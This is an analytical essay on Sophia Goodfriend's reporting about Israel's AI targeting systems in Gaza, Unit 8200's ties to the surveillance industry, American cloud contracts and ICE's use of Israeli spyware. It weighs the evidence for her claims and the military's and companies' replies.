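Human Rights Watch found data that the military had apparently posted online by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. They resembled press descriptions of a system that tracks phones to estimate how many people have left an area. If three-quarters of the phones in a block had gone, such a system would estimate that five people remained in a building that normally houses 20. If the families in that building had stayed, or taken in relatives, the true number would be at least four times the estimate. The military says its estimates have been highly accurate and that commanders also use visual surveillance when they can, but accepts that certain measures for assessing casualties were not feasible in some phases of the war.

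Abraham's sources said the military set limits of 15 to 20 civilian deaths for killing a low-ranking militant and more than 100 for a senior commander. The military denies ever giving such blanket permission. It says higher expected casualties only meant that a strike needed approval from a higher rank, and that it never authorised a strike expected to endanger more than 100 people just to kill one Hamas commander.

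In an earlier RUSI commentary, Sylvia had thought it unlikely that the Gospel was as sophisticated and autonomous as journalists suggested. After the Lavender report he still held that nobody could verify the claims without access to the systems, but the number of targets struck made him doubt that people were analysing each one thoroughly. He concluded that the army had used AI to speed up and expand its targeting rather than to refine it. The military argued that most of its munitions are precision-guided, but Sylvia replied that a guided 2,000-pound bomb is precise if it hits the intended building and can still kill people far from it.

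### How much of the death toll is due to AI?

By late April 2024, six and a half months into the war, Israel had killed more than 34,000 Palestinians, according to figures Goodfriend gave in *+972*. Nobody has established how many would have died if the army had not used Lavender and the Gospel.

Part of the difficulty is that AI and policy multiply each other's effects. If, for illustration, software doubled the number of strikes and looser rules tripled the deaths per strike, deaths would rise sixfold. The software alone would have doubled deaths and the rules alone would have tripled them, so a large part of the increase requires both, and no calculation can assign that part to one or the other.

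Goodfriend attributes the violence mainly to policy. In *Killing at Scale* (2025), she cites the newspaper *Yedioth Ahronoth*'s account of a cabinet meeting on 9 October 2023. The air force had struck 1,500 targets in 48 hours, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, said the army did not have that many approved targets. Netanyahu replied that he was not interested in targets and told him to "take down houses". Goodfriend concludes that the violence resulted from "concerted decisions" by a prime minister and commanders eager to obey him.

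The exchange also suggests that if a shortage of approved targets was holding the bombing back, software that produced more of them removed a real limit. A *Washington Post* investigation republished by the NZ Herald found that later in the war the Gospel quickly refilled the army's target list, which let the campaign continue without interruption. But a prime minister willing to bomb without targets might have got his way without a list. The best-supported conclusion is that political leaders wanted a very destructive campaign and that AI made it easier to carry out through the army's normal approval process.

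In the same piece, Goodfriend quotes a reservist as saying that the army wanted to bomb as much as possible, "so they let the machines do it". In the earlier *Kill Lists*, the intelligence veteran she calls Alon said that letting the machines do it was "the simplest thing for them" and, in a separate remark, that they wanted to bomb as much as they could. The later version joins the two remarks with "so", which makes the wish to bomb the reason for using the machines. The difference is small, but the quotation is her main interview evidence on cause and effect, so the earlier wording is safer to use.

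In *Deadly Slop*, a July 2025 essay in The Baffler, Goodfriend looked beyond Israel's government to explain what keeps such wars going. She argued that technology companies flock to conflict zones because death and destruction give them data to improve their products. In February 2024, Brigadier General Yael Grossman, who commanded a military technology unit, had similarly boasted to an audience at Tel Aviv University that "friction creates data". A few years earlier, generals had promoted the same kind of technology in the West Bank as a way to reduce friction. Grossman's remark shows that the army saw the war as useful for developing technology, but it doesn't show that anyone prolonged the fighting for that purpose.

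By July 2026, in an essay for the New York Review, Goodfriend was describing the systems and the policies as joint causes. She lists three changes in policy: the army allowed more civilian deaths per strike, attacked at night when people were at home with their families, and treated money changers and lookouts as valid targets. An essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes the ways such software affects people's responses to its recommendations from the ways it increases the supply of lawful targets. Better checking would help with the first problem but do little about the second, because an army with an almost unlimited supply of lawful targets can kill a great many bystanders without misidentifying a target.

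### The loss of moral skill

In her 2026 conference paper, Goodfriend gives the software a larger role, claiming that analysts lose moral judgement. She calls this "de-skilling", meaning that workers lose an ability because a machine has taken over the task. An analyst who listens to a man's calls for weeks may learn that he has children and is doubtful about Hamas. One who just searches for his name sees a few translated lines and has less reason to hesitate before approving a strike on his home.

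Her claim that people decide seems to conflict with her 2024 argument that the tools have damaged their ability to do so. The best way to reconcile the claims is to apply them to different people. Ministers and generals chose the campaign's aim, its pace and how many civilian deaths to allow. Analysts then worked under conditions that left little room for thought. A commander who organises the work so that nobody has time to object has made a decision and remains responsible for what follows.

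A stronger version of the 2026 claim, that the software would dull anyone's judgement whatever the orders, would come close to the "techno-determinism" that Goodfriend criticises in *Killing at Scale*. Her interviews do not support it either. As a conscript, Alon had used tools that ranked West Bank Palestinians by risk, yet within a week of returning to his base in October 2023 he realised that the army was more intent on revenge than on lasting security. David said that some of his colleagues were shocked by talk of killing hundreds of civilians but would "compartmentalise their moral feelings", while others did not care. People who put a feeling aside still have it, so what he describes sounds more like suppressed judgement than lost skill. But the veterans who agree to speak to Goodfriend are probably those whose judgement survived, and they can't tell her how many others lost theirs.

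### Responsibility and the officers in *NAZA*

Goodfriend now holds more people responsible than she did in 2024, when she named Israel's political and military leaders and the technology companies that supplied them. By October 2026, in *The Nation*, she was also writing about the young, secular and apparently liberal officers who prepared the strikes.

Abraham told Democracy Now! that AI-based warfare "allows people to escape accountability". The division of labour helps explain how, because a developer sets the weights, an analyst approves a name, and a commander who has never seen the underlying intelligence approves the strike. The military presents this separation as a safeguard, since no one person can both identify a target and order an attack on it. But it also allows each person involved to believe that someone else made the real decision. Avi, a Unit 8200 veteran who helped organise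 a 2014 letter of refusal, told Goodfriend that sitting in an office and setting the parameters for civilian deaths was "the ultimate abdication of responsibility".

Abraham and Szor's documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage, shows whistleblowers with their identities hidden. Balmer (2026) reported from the premiere, in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, that one officer describes "mass killing on an industrial scale". Another calls coordinating the strikes "fun".

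In October 2026 the military replied that the interviewees knew only the early, intelligence stages of targeting and were guessing about the rest, according to Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (2026). It also said that it assesses the results of its strikes and has reviewed hundreds of incidents. According to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026), the military complained that the film gives no dates, places or casualty figures for the strikes it describes, and rejected an interviewee's view that the campaign was genocide. The point about early stages is reasonable where officers talk about final casualty estimates, but it does not answer what they say about their own work, such as how long they spent on a name. The military could settle that by publishing the time its systems recorded for each approval.

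Goodfriend is interested in how the work came to feel normal, and she contrasts the officers with an earlier generation. On 22 July 2002 an Israeli pilot dropped a one-ton bomb on a Gaza City apartment building to kill Salah Shehadeh, a founder of Hamas's armed wing. It also killed his aide, his wife, three sons and nine other civilians. Twenty-seven pilots later signed a letter refusing to take part in operations they called "illegal and immoral". Goodfriend writes that this was the first and last coordinated protest of its kind among Israeli pilots. In her view, two decades of remote and automated warfare help explain why the officers in *NAZA* experienced far deadlier strikes as routine.

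Technology is only one of the things that changed between the two cases. The officers in the film were working in the weeks after Hamas-led militants killed nearly 1,200 people in Israel, and David told Goodfriend that his own thinking had "regressed" at that time. The pilots did not refuse immediately either. Their letter appeared in September 2003, fourteen months after the bombing. The officers who spoke to Abraham also dissented, by giving evidence against their own army.

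Intelligence personnel, who more closely resemble the people in the film, have kept refusing. Forty-three veterans of Unit 8200 signed the 2014 letter, which condemned the harm their work did to innocent Palestinians. In 2024, David and 41 other reservists signed another letter, which called for a deal to free the Israeli hostages but did not mention the civilians killed in Gaza. A few days later, however, David told Goodfriend that the mass bombings had been "depraved".

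## Intelligence veterans, exports and cloud contracts, 2022 to 2026

### The testing-ground argument

Very few veterans of Unit 8200 have signed letters of refusal, and many more have gone into Israel's technology industry, where surveillance companies pay well for their skills. Goodfriend treats this career path as part of the testing-ground argument, the claim that Israeli firms develop products on Palestinians under military rule and then sell them abroad as proven. She made the argument in several articles in 2022, including "The Start-Up Spy State", her report from an arms fair.

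The argument starts with the law. Palestinians in the occupied territories have no effective privacy protection against the army, so it can collect their data and test new products on them without the lawsuits that might stop it elsewhere. Soldiers use early versions and learn what works. After their service, they found or join companies that use the Israeli army's experience to sell to foreign governments. Some of these steps can be true even when others aren't. For example, a veteran may bring excellent programming skills to a firm whose product was never tested on Palestinians.

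One of Goodfriend's examples is Oosto, a facial recognition company formerly called AnyVision. In 2020, outside lawyers audited the company and confirmed that checkpoints between Israel and the West Bank used its software, but they found no evidence for press reports that the company ran a mass surveillance programme inside the West Bank. Microsoft, which had invested in the company, sold its stake anyway. A company can cite checkpoint use to foreign buyers, which fits her argument, but scanning faces at a fixed crossing is more like airport passport control than like soldiers photographing people on the street for Blue Wolf. Another example, Cellebrite, sells police forces equipment that extracts data from seized phones.

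Her third example, NSO Group, makes the spyware Pegasus, which takes full control of a phone remotely. Goodfriend had told the company's history in *'We violated people's privacy for a living'*, a November 2021 report for +972 Magazine. Shalev Hulio, who co-founded NSO in 2010, first marketed the software as a way for mobile phone companies to repair customers' devices from a distance. Intelligence officials from Israel and the European Union then asked him to develop it further. NSO hired developers from Unit 8200 and sent young veterans abroad to train its customers. A 2014 job advertisement on the unit's alumni page promised "60% time abroad", and salaries reportedly exceeded $30,000 a month.

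Unit 8200 clearly supplied NSO with staff. It is less clear that the army tested Pegasus on Palestinians before NSO exported it. Hulio entered the industry long after his military service, and the product began as a repair tool. Investigators found Pegasus on the phones of six Palestinian human rights advocates and three senior Palestinian Authority officials in late 2021, when NSO had already been selling it abroad for years. Earlier trials may have gone undiscovered, but the known order of events does not fit the claim that testing on Palestinians came first.

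*The Strongman's Surveillance State*, Goodfriend's September 2025 essay in Boston Review, describes how spyware affected Salah Hamouri, a lawyer and one of the six. Hamouri had noticed activity on his Instagram account while his phone was in a gym locker. He told Goodfriend in 2022 that he spent months offline after a forensic scan confirmed the hack. He was carrying a pink flip phone when they met.

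The best evidence for the testing step comes from two intelligence veterans whom Goodfriend calls G and B in the 2021 report. G said that many surveillance companies supply the Israeli army before they export. B said the military can provide data that companies "can't get without working closely with them on prototypes". Both men had seen these arrangements from the inside, but neither named a surveillance product that began as an army prototype and was later sold abroad.

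### From Unit 8200 to the start-ups and back

G recalled that his unit got days off to tour artificial intelligence start-ups in Tel Aviv. He said chief executives there showed off systems that they then sold to the military and told the soldiers they would make promising employees. B received an offer to stay in his unit after his discharge as an employee of a private firm. "The only thing that changes is your salary," he said. Units also held hackathons (short programming competitions) and invited veterans and company staff.

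Yossi Sariel, who led Unit 8200 from 2021 to 2024, wanted to rebuild it on the model of a start-up. Goodfriend describes his programme in *Militarised AI*, her January 2025 post for the London Review of Books. Some soldiers worked in what their officers called "AI factories", where they developed speech-to-text software for Palestinian Arabic, tagged phrases for keyword searches, and made classified systems easier to use. Microsoft received millions of dollars to host workshops and private development meetings for Israeli intelligence units.

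After 7 October 2023, people also moved from technology companies into the army, which called up 360,000 reservists. Among them were senior staff from the Tel Aviv offices of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Bombing and the ground invasion were producing more data than the army's computers could handle, and according to Goodfriend these reservists asked their employers for help. Their two roles gave the companies a sales channel that ordinary suppliers lack, because people inside the army already knew the product and whom to contact.

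Other reservists took battlefield problems back to small companies. In *Israeli military tech start-ups cash in on two years of war*, Rubin (2026) describes Kela, a start-up whose staff had seen drones fail in places such as Lebanon because of electronic jamming and lost signals. They built prototypes guided by fibre-optic cable, which jamming doesn't affect. Experience in war clearly shaped this product, but it was experience of fighting an enemy who could jam drones, so it doesn't support the more specific claim that control over a civilian population improves surveillance software.

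The Israeli Defence Ministry itself promotes the link between war and sales. Israel's arms exports rose from $8.3 billion in 2020 to a record $14.8 billion in 2024, an increase of 78 per cent. Israel Katz, the defence minister, called the growth "a direct result" of the army's successes against Hamas, Hezbollah and others. But the total covers all military products, including missiles and air defence. Europe bought 54 per cent, and European governments have been rearming since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. They might have bought much of the same equipment without a war in Gaza, so the total doesn't measure how much demand the war created for surveillance or AI.

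Hulio left NSO's top job in 2022. On 7 November 2023, according to MERIP's *The Genocide Will Be Automated* (2024), he recorded a video near Gaza to launch a new company, Dream Security. The setting was good advertising a month after the 7 October attack, although there had hardly been time to show that the product worked there.

### What the American companies supplied

*Militarised AI* is about documents, leaked in January 2025, on large American technology companies' work for the Israeli military. Truthout summarised a separate Associated Press investigation that named more suppliers. Between them they reported the following:

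| Company | What it reportedly supplied |
|---|---|
| Google | Vertex, a platform for applying AI algorithms to data; access to Gemini, an AI assistant; cloud services under Project Nimbus |
| Microsoft | Azure cloud computing, and OpenAI's GPT-4 through Azure |
| Amazon | Storage for data used in operations across Gaza; cloud services under Project Nimbus |
| Cisco and Dell | Server farms or data centres |
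| Red Hat, owned by IBM | Cloud computing services |
| Palantir | Data analysis under a "strategic partnership" |

In 2021, Israel signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Google and Amazon. According to Middle East Eye, *The Washington Post* reported that Google "rushed to sell" AI tools to Israel after the October attack because it feared losing the business to Amazon. The newspaper did not confirm how Israel used the tools.

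Most of these services are general-purpose. A hospital could rent the same storage, and a newspaper could use the same model to transcribe interviews. Building a targeting system such as Lavender also requires choosing its features, weights and threshold. No report in the table describes an American company making those choices. The Israeli military made them, using computers and tools that it partly rented.

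A general service can still affect whom the army kills. Gizmodo's *The Destruction in Gaza Is What the Future of AI Warfare Looks* notes the Associated Press finding that the army used OpenAI models, bought through Azure, to transcribe and translate intercepted communications. It also cites a *Washington Post* report that an internal Israeli audit had found inaccuracies in some of the translation models. If a program turns a harmless sentence into a threatening one, an analyst may approve a strike without hearing the original. Storage matters too, because an army that can keep years of calls can search the earlier conversations of someone it has only recently become interested in.

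Goodfriend writes that use of GPT-4 through Azure rose twenty-fold but doesn't give the starting level, so readers cannot tell whether this was a large operation or a small trial that grew. She also reports that the army "wanted to repurpose" Gemini to sift text and audio and recommend operations, which describes a plan and not necessarily a working system.

Her larger claim is that the companies gained as much as the army. In exchange for technology and expertise, she writes, the army offered them "access to an unlimited supply of data". This would extend the testing-ground argument to Silicon Valley, but it requires more evidence than showing that the sales took place. Renting storage to a customer does not in itself give a company the right to read the customer's data or train its own models on it. *Militarised AI* cites no contract term or document that gave any company this right. The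 companies did earn money, and their engineers presumably learned from working for a demanding customer, but these benefits are more modest than access to the army's data.

### What the companies replied

In April 2024, when reporters asked Google about its dealings with the army, its spokeswoman Anna Kowalczyk, whom Goodfriend quotes, said the work was "not directed at" secret or military computing connected with weapons or intelligence. The army's reported access to Vertex and Gemini is hard to reconcile with this statement. Google could defend the statement by saying that the army used the tools for office work, or that a contract not "directed at" intelligence may still allow intelligence use. Neither defence would establish what the army did with the products.

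In May 2025 Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In August the *Guardian*, with +972 and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. On 25 September Microsoft announced that its own review supported parts of the report, and that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Defence Ministry.

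Microsoft's decision was narrower than some accounts suggest. The company kept other contracts with Israel, including cybersecurity work, although Jewish Currents' *The Myth of Israeli Innovation* (2025) describes it as having suspended Israel's use of Azure. The decision also did not affect Project Nimbus, to which Microsoft is not a party. The episode shows that a supplier can find out enough about a military customer to act, at least after journalists have told it what to investigate. It also weakens the defence that a cloud company cannot be responsible for customer activity it is unable to see.

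A listed supplier may also be less involved in targeting than its reputation suggests. Palantir agreed its partnership with Israel's Defence Ministry in January 2024. But Poulson, in *Israeli competitor to Palantir is proposing "BORDERINT" traveler risk assessments*, cites a report in the Israeli newspaper *Globes* that the Military Intelligence Directorate, which includes Unit 8200, had rejected Palantir. If so, the ministry deal is poor evidence that the analysts who chose targets used Palantir's software.

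### The DefenseTech Summit

On 10 December 2024, Goodfriend attended Israel's first DefenseTech Summit, a two-day event at Tel Aviv University for officials, weapons manufacturers and American investors. She queued for her badge with representatives of Google Cloud and soldiers from Mafat, the military's research and development arm. On stage, people from Palantir, the venture capital firm Sequoia and the Israeli arms company Elbit joined the Defence Ministry's director-general and the head of the army's big data and AI unit. Palantir's Noam Perski told the audience that people who used to be tech bros "are now defense tech bros".

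Goodfriend wrote that the event felt like a celebration of a new era of "techno-militarization" that Donald Trump's re-election had begun. Her report is good evidence of how the participants wanted investors to see them. Eight months after Google had played down its military work, its cloud staff attended a defence technology event. They may have gone to sell, to recruit or just to listen. A trade fair also attracts the companies keenest on military business.

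The organisers repeated the event a year later. JNS's *Over 100 start-ups contributed to Israel's war effort* describes a special appeal to reservists returning from Gaza and Lebanon with first-hand knowledge of what the army lacked. G and B had described this path as an informal network, but it was now part of the official recruitment message.

### Surveillance firms and postwar Gaza

A US military compound opened in southern Israel after the ceasefire of October 2025, and about 200 American personnel worked there on Trump's plan for Gaza. In a November 2025 article for +972, also published by Responsible Statecraft as *In new peace, US firms will help Israel spy on and target*, Goodfriend reported that two American surveillance companies, Palantir and Dataminr, were included in the planning. The magazine had seen a seating chart that listed a "Maven Field Service Representative". Maven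 is a Palantir platform that combines satellite images, intercepted communications and other data for American commanders, who have used it to guide air strikes. Presentations at the compound had shown Palantir's logo and the name of Dataminr, which monitors social media.

A US Army photograph taken there on 12 November shows personnel in front of a monitor running Palantir's software, so the company's presence is hard to dispute. Its significance is less certain, because American forces already used Maven in Yemen, Syria and Iraq, and soldiers posted abroad normally bring their own systems. The seating chart therefore does not establish that either company had won a new contract for Gaza.

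Goodfriend infers that data the Americans gather would reach Israel. This has a solid precedent, since documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed the US National Security Agency giving Israeli intelligence raw communications data about Palestinians. She also connects the software to proposals for fenced compounds of about 25,000 Gazans each. Israel wanted its domestic intelligence service to approve everyone who entered, mainly by checking for ties to Hamas. Hamas had governed Gaza since 2007, so hundreds of thousands of people had such ties through jobs in schools, hospitals or the police. A program that maps connections between people would help with this screening and produce a very long list of people to exclude.

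But she makes firmer claims where she has less evidence. She first writes that the companies' presence "suggests" lasting Israeli control and that they "may" play a role in security coordination. A few paragraphs later, she writes that their products "will allow" American-managed forces to carry out surveillance for Israel. Neither company answered her request for comment. Her warning about what the software would make possible is well founded, but she documents no case of anyone using it to screen a Gazan.

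### US immigration enforcement

In early 2026, Goodfriend argued in the +972 Magazine article *ICE operations increasingly resemble Israeli occupation. That's no coincidence* that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports migrants, was adapting surveillance tactics from Gaza. She discussed the subject again that February in a podcast interview for the Foundation for Middle East Peace.

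The clearest link is a $2 million contract with Paragon, an Israeli spyware company and rival of NSO. Goodfriend dates the deal to 2023, but Human Rights Watch (2024) says it was signed in September 2024. The Biden administration froze the contract the following month, less than a week after *Wired* reported it, and officials said they were checking whether it complied with an executive order on spyware. The Trump administration reactivated it in 2025. Reason's *What Is ICE Doing With This Israeli Spyware Firm* (2025) notes that the government never published details of the review.

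Paragon is best known for Graphite, spyware that can get into a phone without its owner clicking on anything. Goodfriend writes of "arming" the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, with the company's spyware. But the public summary of the contract did not name a product, and the digital rights group Access Now said after the reactivation that public information did not make clear which technology ICE had bought. Graphite is a reasonable guess because it is Paragon's one famous product. The fear of abuse is also well founded, because researchers found that Graphite had been used to spy on journalists and humanitarian workers in Italy.

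AE Industrial Partners, an American investment firm, bought Paragon in December 2024. According to Quintin, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the government reportedly revived the contract because Paragon's US arm now had American owners, which let ICE get around the executive order's restrictions on foreign-controlled spyware. Israeli veterans still developed the product in Tel Aviv, where Goodfriend visited their offices in August 2025, but at least part of the profits now went to Florida.

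Much of the rest of her case relies on similarities between ICE and Israeli practices. ICE has offered Palantir $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a surveillance database, and has detained people with valid visas over social media posts about Palestine. Israel also keeps large databases and arrests people over posts. But Palantir is American, and two governments that want to find people in a large population will tend to buy similar tools whether or not either copies the other. Stronger evidence that ICE took a tactic from Gaza would be a training record, a purchase from an Israeli supplier, or an official's statement of where the idea came from. The Paragon contract is evidence of this kind for spyware, though it does not show that the product was first tried out in Gaza.

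### Do critics repeat the sales pitch?

Some of the sharpest objections to this argument come from other critics of Israel. In July 2023, Shir Hever, an economist who studies the Israeli arms industry, warned in *How AI can be used to legitimize Israeli apartheid* that activists who stress the terrible power of Israeli weapons may reproduce the propaganda that sells them. Mondoweiss and Truthout both published the piece. Hever wrote that Goodfriend had warned in +972 about the army's use of AI, but that her only source was the army itself. He probably meant her June 2023 article on automated weapons, published a few weeks earlier.

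Hever's example was Legion-X, a drone swarm that Elbit had advertised as "AI-driven". He said it had fewer AI features than a self-driving car. He also denied that spyware was a special Israeli achievement, saying that American and Russian intelligence agencies have it too but do not sell it.

Hever cited Rhys Machold, a scholar of international relations at the University of Glasgow, who made a fuller case in *The Myth of Israeli Innovation*. Machold accepts that Israel has used AI to bomb Gaza, but he argues that starvation, demolition and sniper fire need little technology, and that Israel depends on American bombs, money and diplomatic protection. When Israel killed the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah in Beirut in 2024, it used American-made 2,000-pound bombs. In Machold's view, the story of Israeli ingenuity hides this dependence and helps attract more foreign support. Activists who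 believe him would concentrate on Western governments and suppliers.

Goodfriend has a good answer to the complaint about sources. Her 2021 report used former intelligence officers and NSO employees as sources, and her research in Hebron drew on residents and on soldiers' testimony about quotas. After the war began, reservists told her about using the targeting tools. Their accounts contradict the sales pitch in places, with soldiers describing tedious data entry and reservists describing falling standards. These sources cannot say whether an Israeli product works better than a foreign competitor's, but her criticism of the army does not depend on that.

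She also shares some of Machold's scepticism. She was citing him by 2023, and he quotes her approvingly on the army's attempts to market itself as a high-tech superpower while failing to eliminate Hamas. *Militarised AI* ends by noting that none of the new applications prevented the October attack. Her work on American cloud companies supports Machold's point about dependence. It also partly supports Hever's 2023 claim that Israel had only commercially available AI, although Unit 8200 was also building its own tools, such as the speech-to-text software for Palestinian Arabic.

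Her answer is weaker where she uses the laboratory image without separating its two meanings. One is that companies sell products by saying the army has used them, which ministers and executives openly confirm. The other is that products improve through use on Palestinians, for which she has little evidence beyond B's remark about data. She asserted the second in November 2025, when she wrote that Israel's power over Gaza had made it "the ideal incubator" for a militarised AI industry, a claim that companies could use in their own marketing.

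Hever's point about spyware also suggests another explanation for NSO's success. If several countries can make such software but few let companies sell it to foreign governments, export permission may matter more than testing. This fits well with Goodfriend's own account of Israel using spyware sales to build relations with the United Arab Emirates, Morocco, Azerbaijan and Saudi Arabia. A researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing Israeli surveillance companies that had supplied the army with similar ones that had not, to see which won more foreign contracts under the same export rules.
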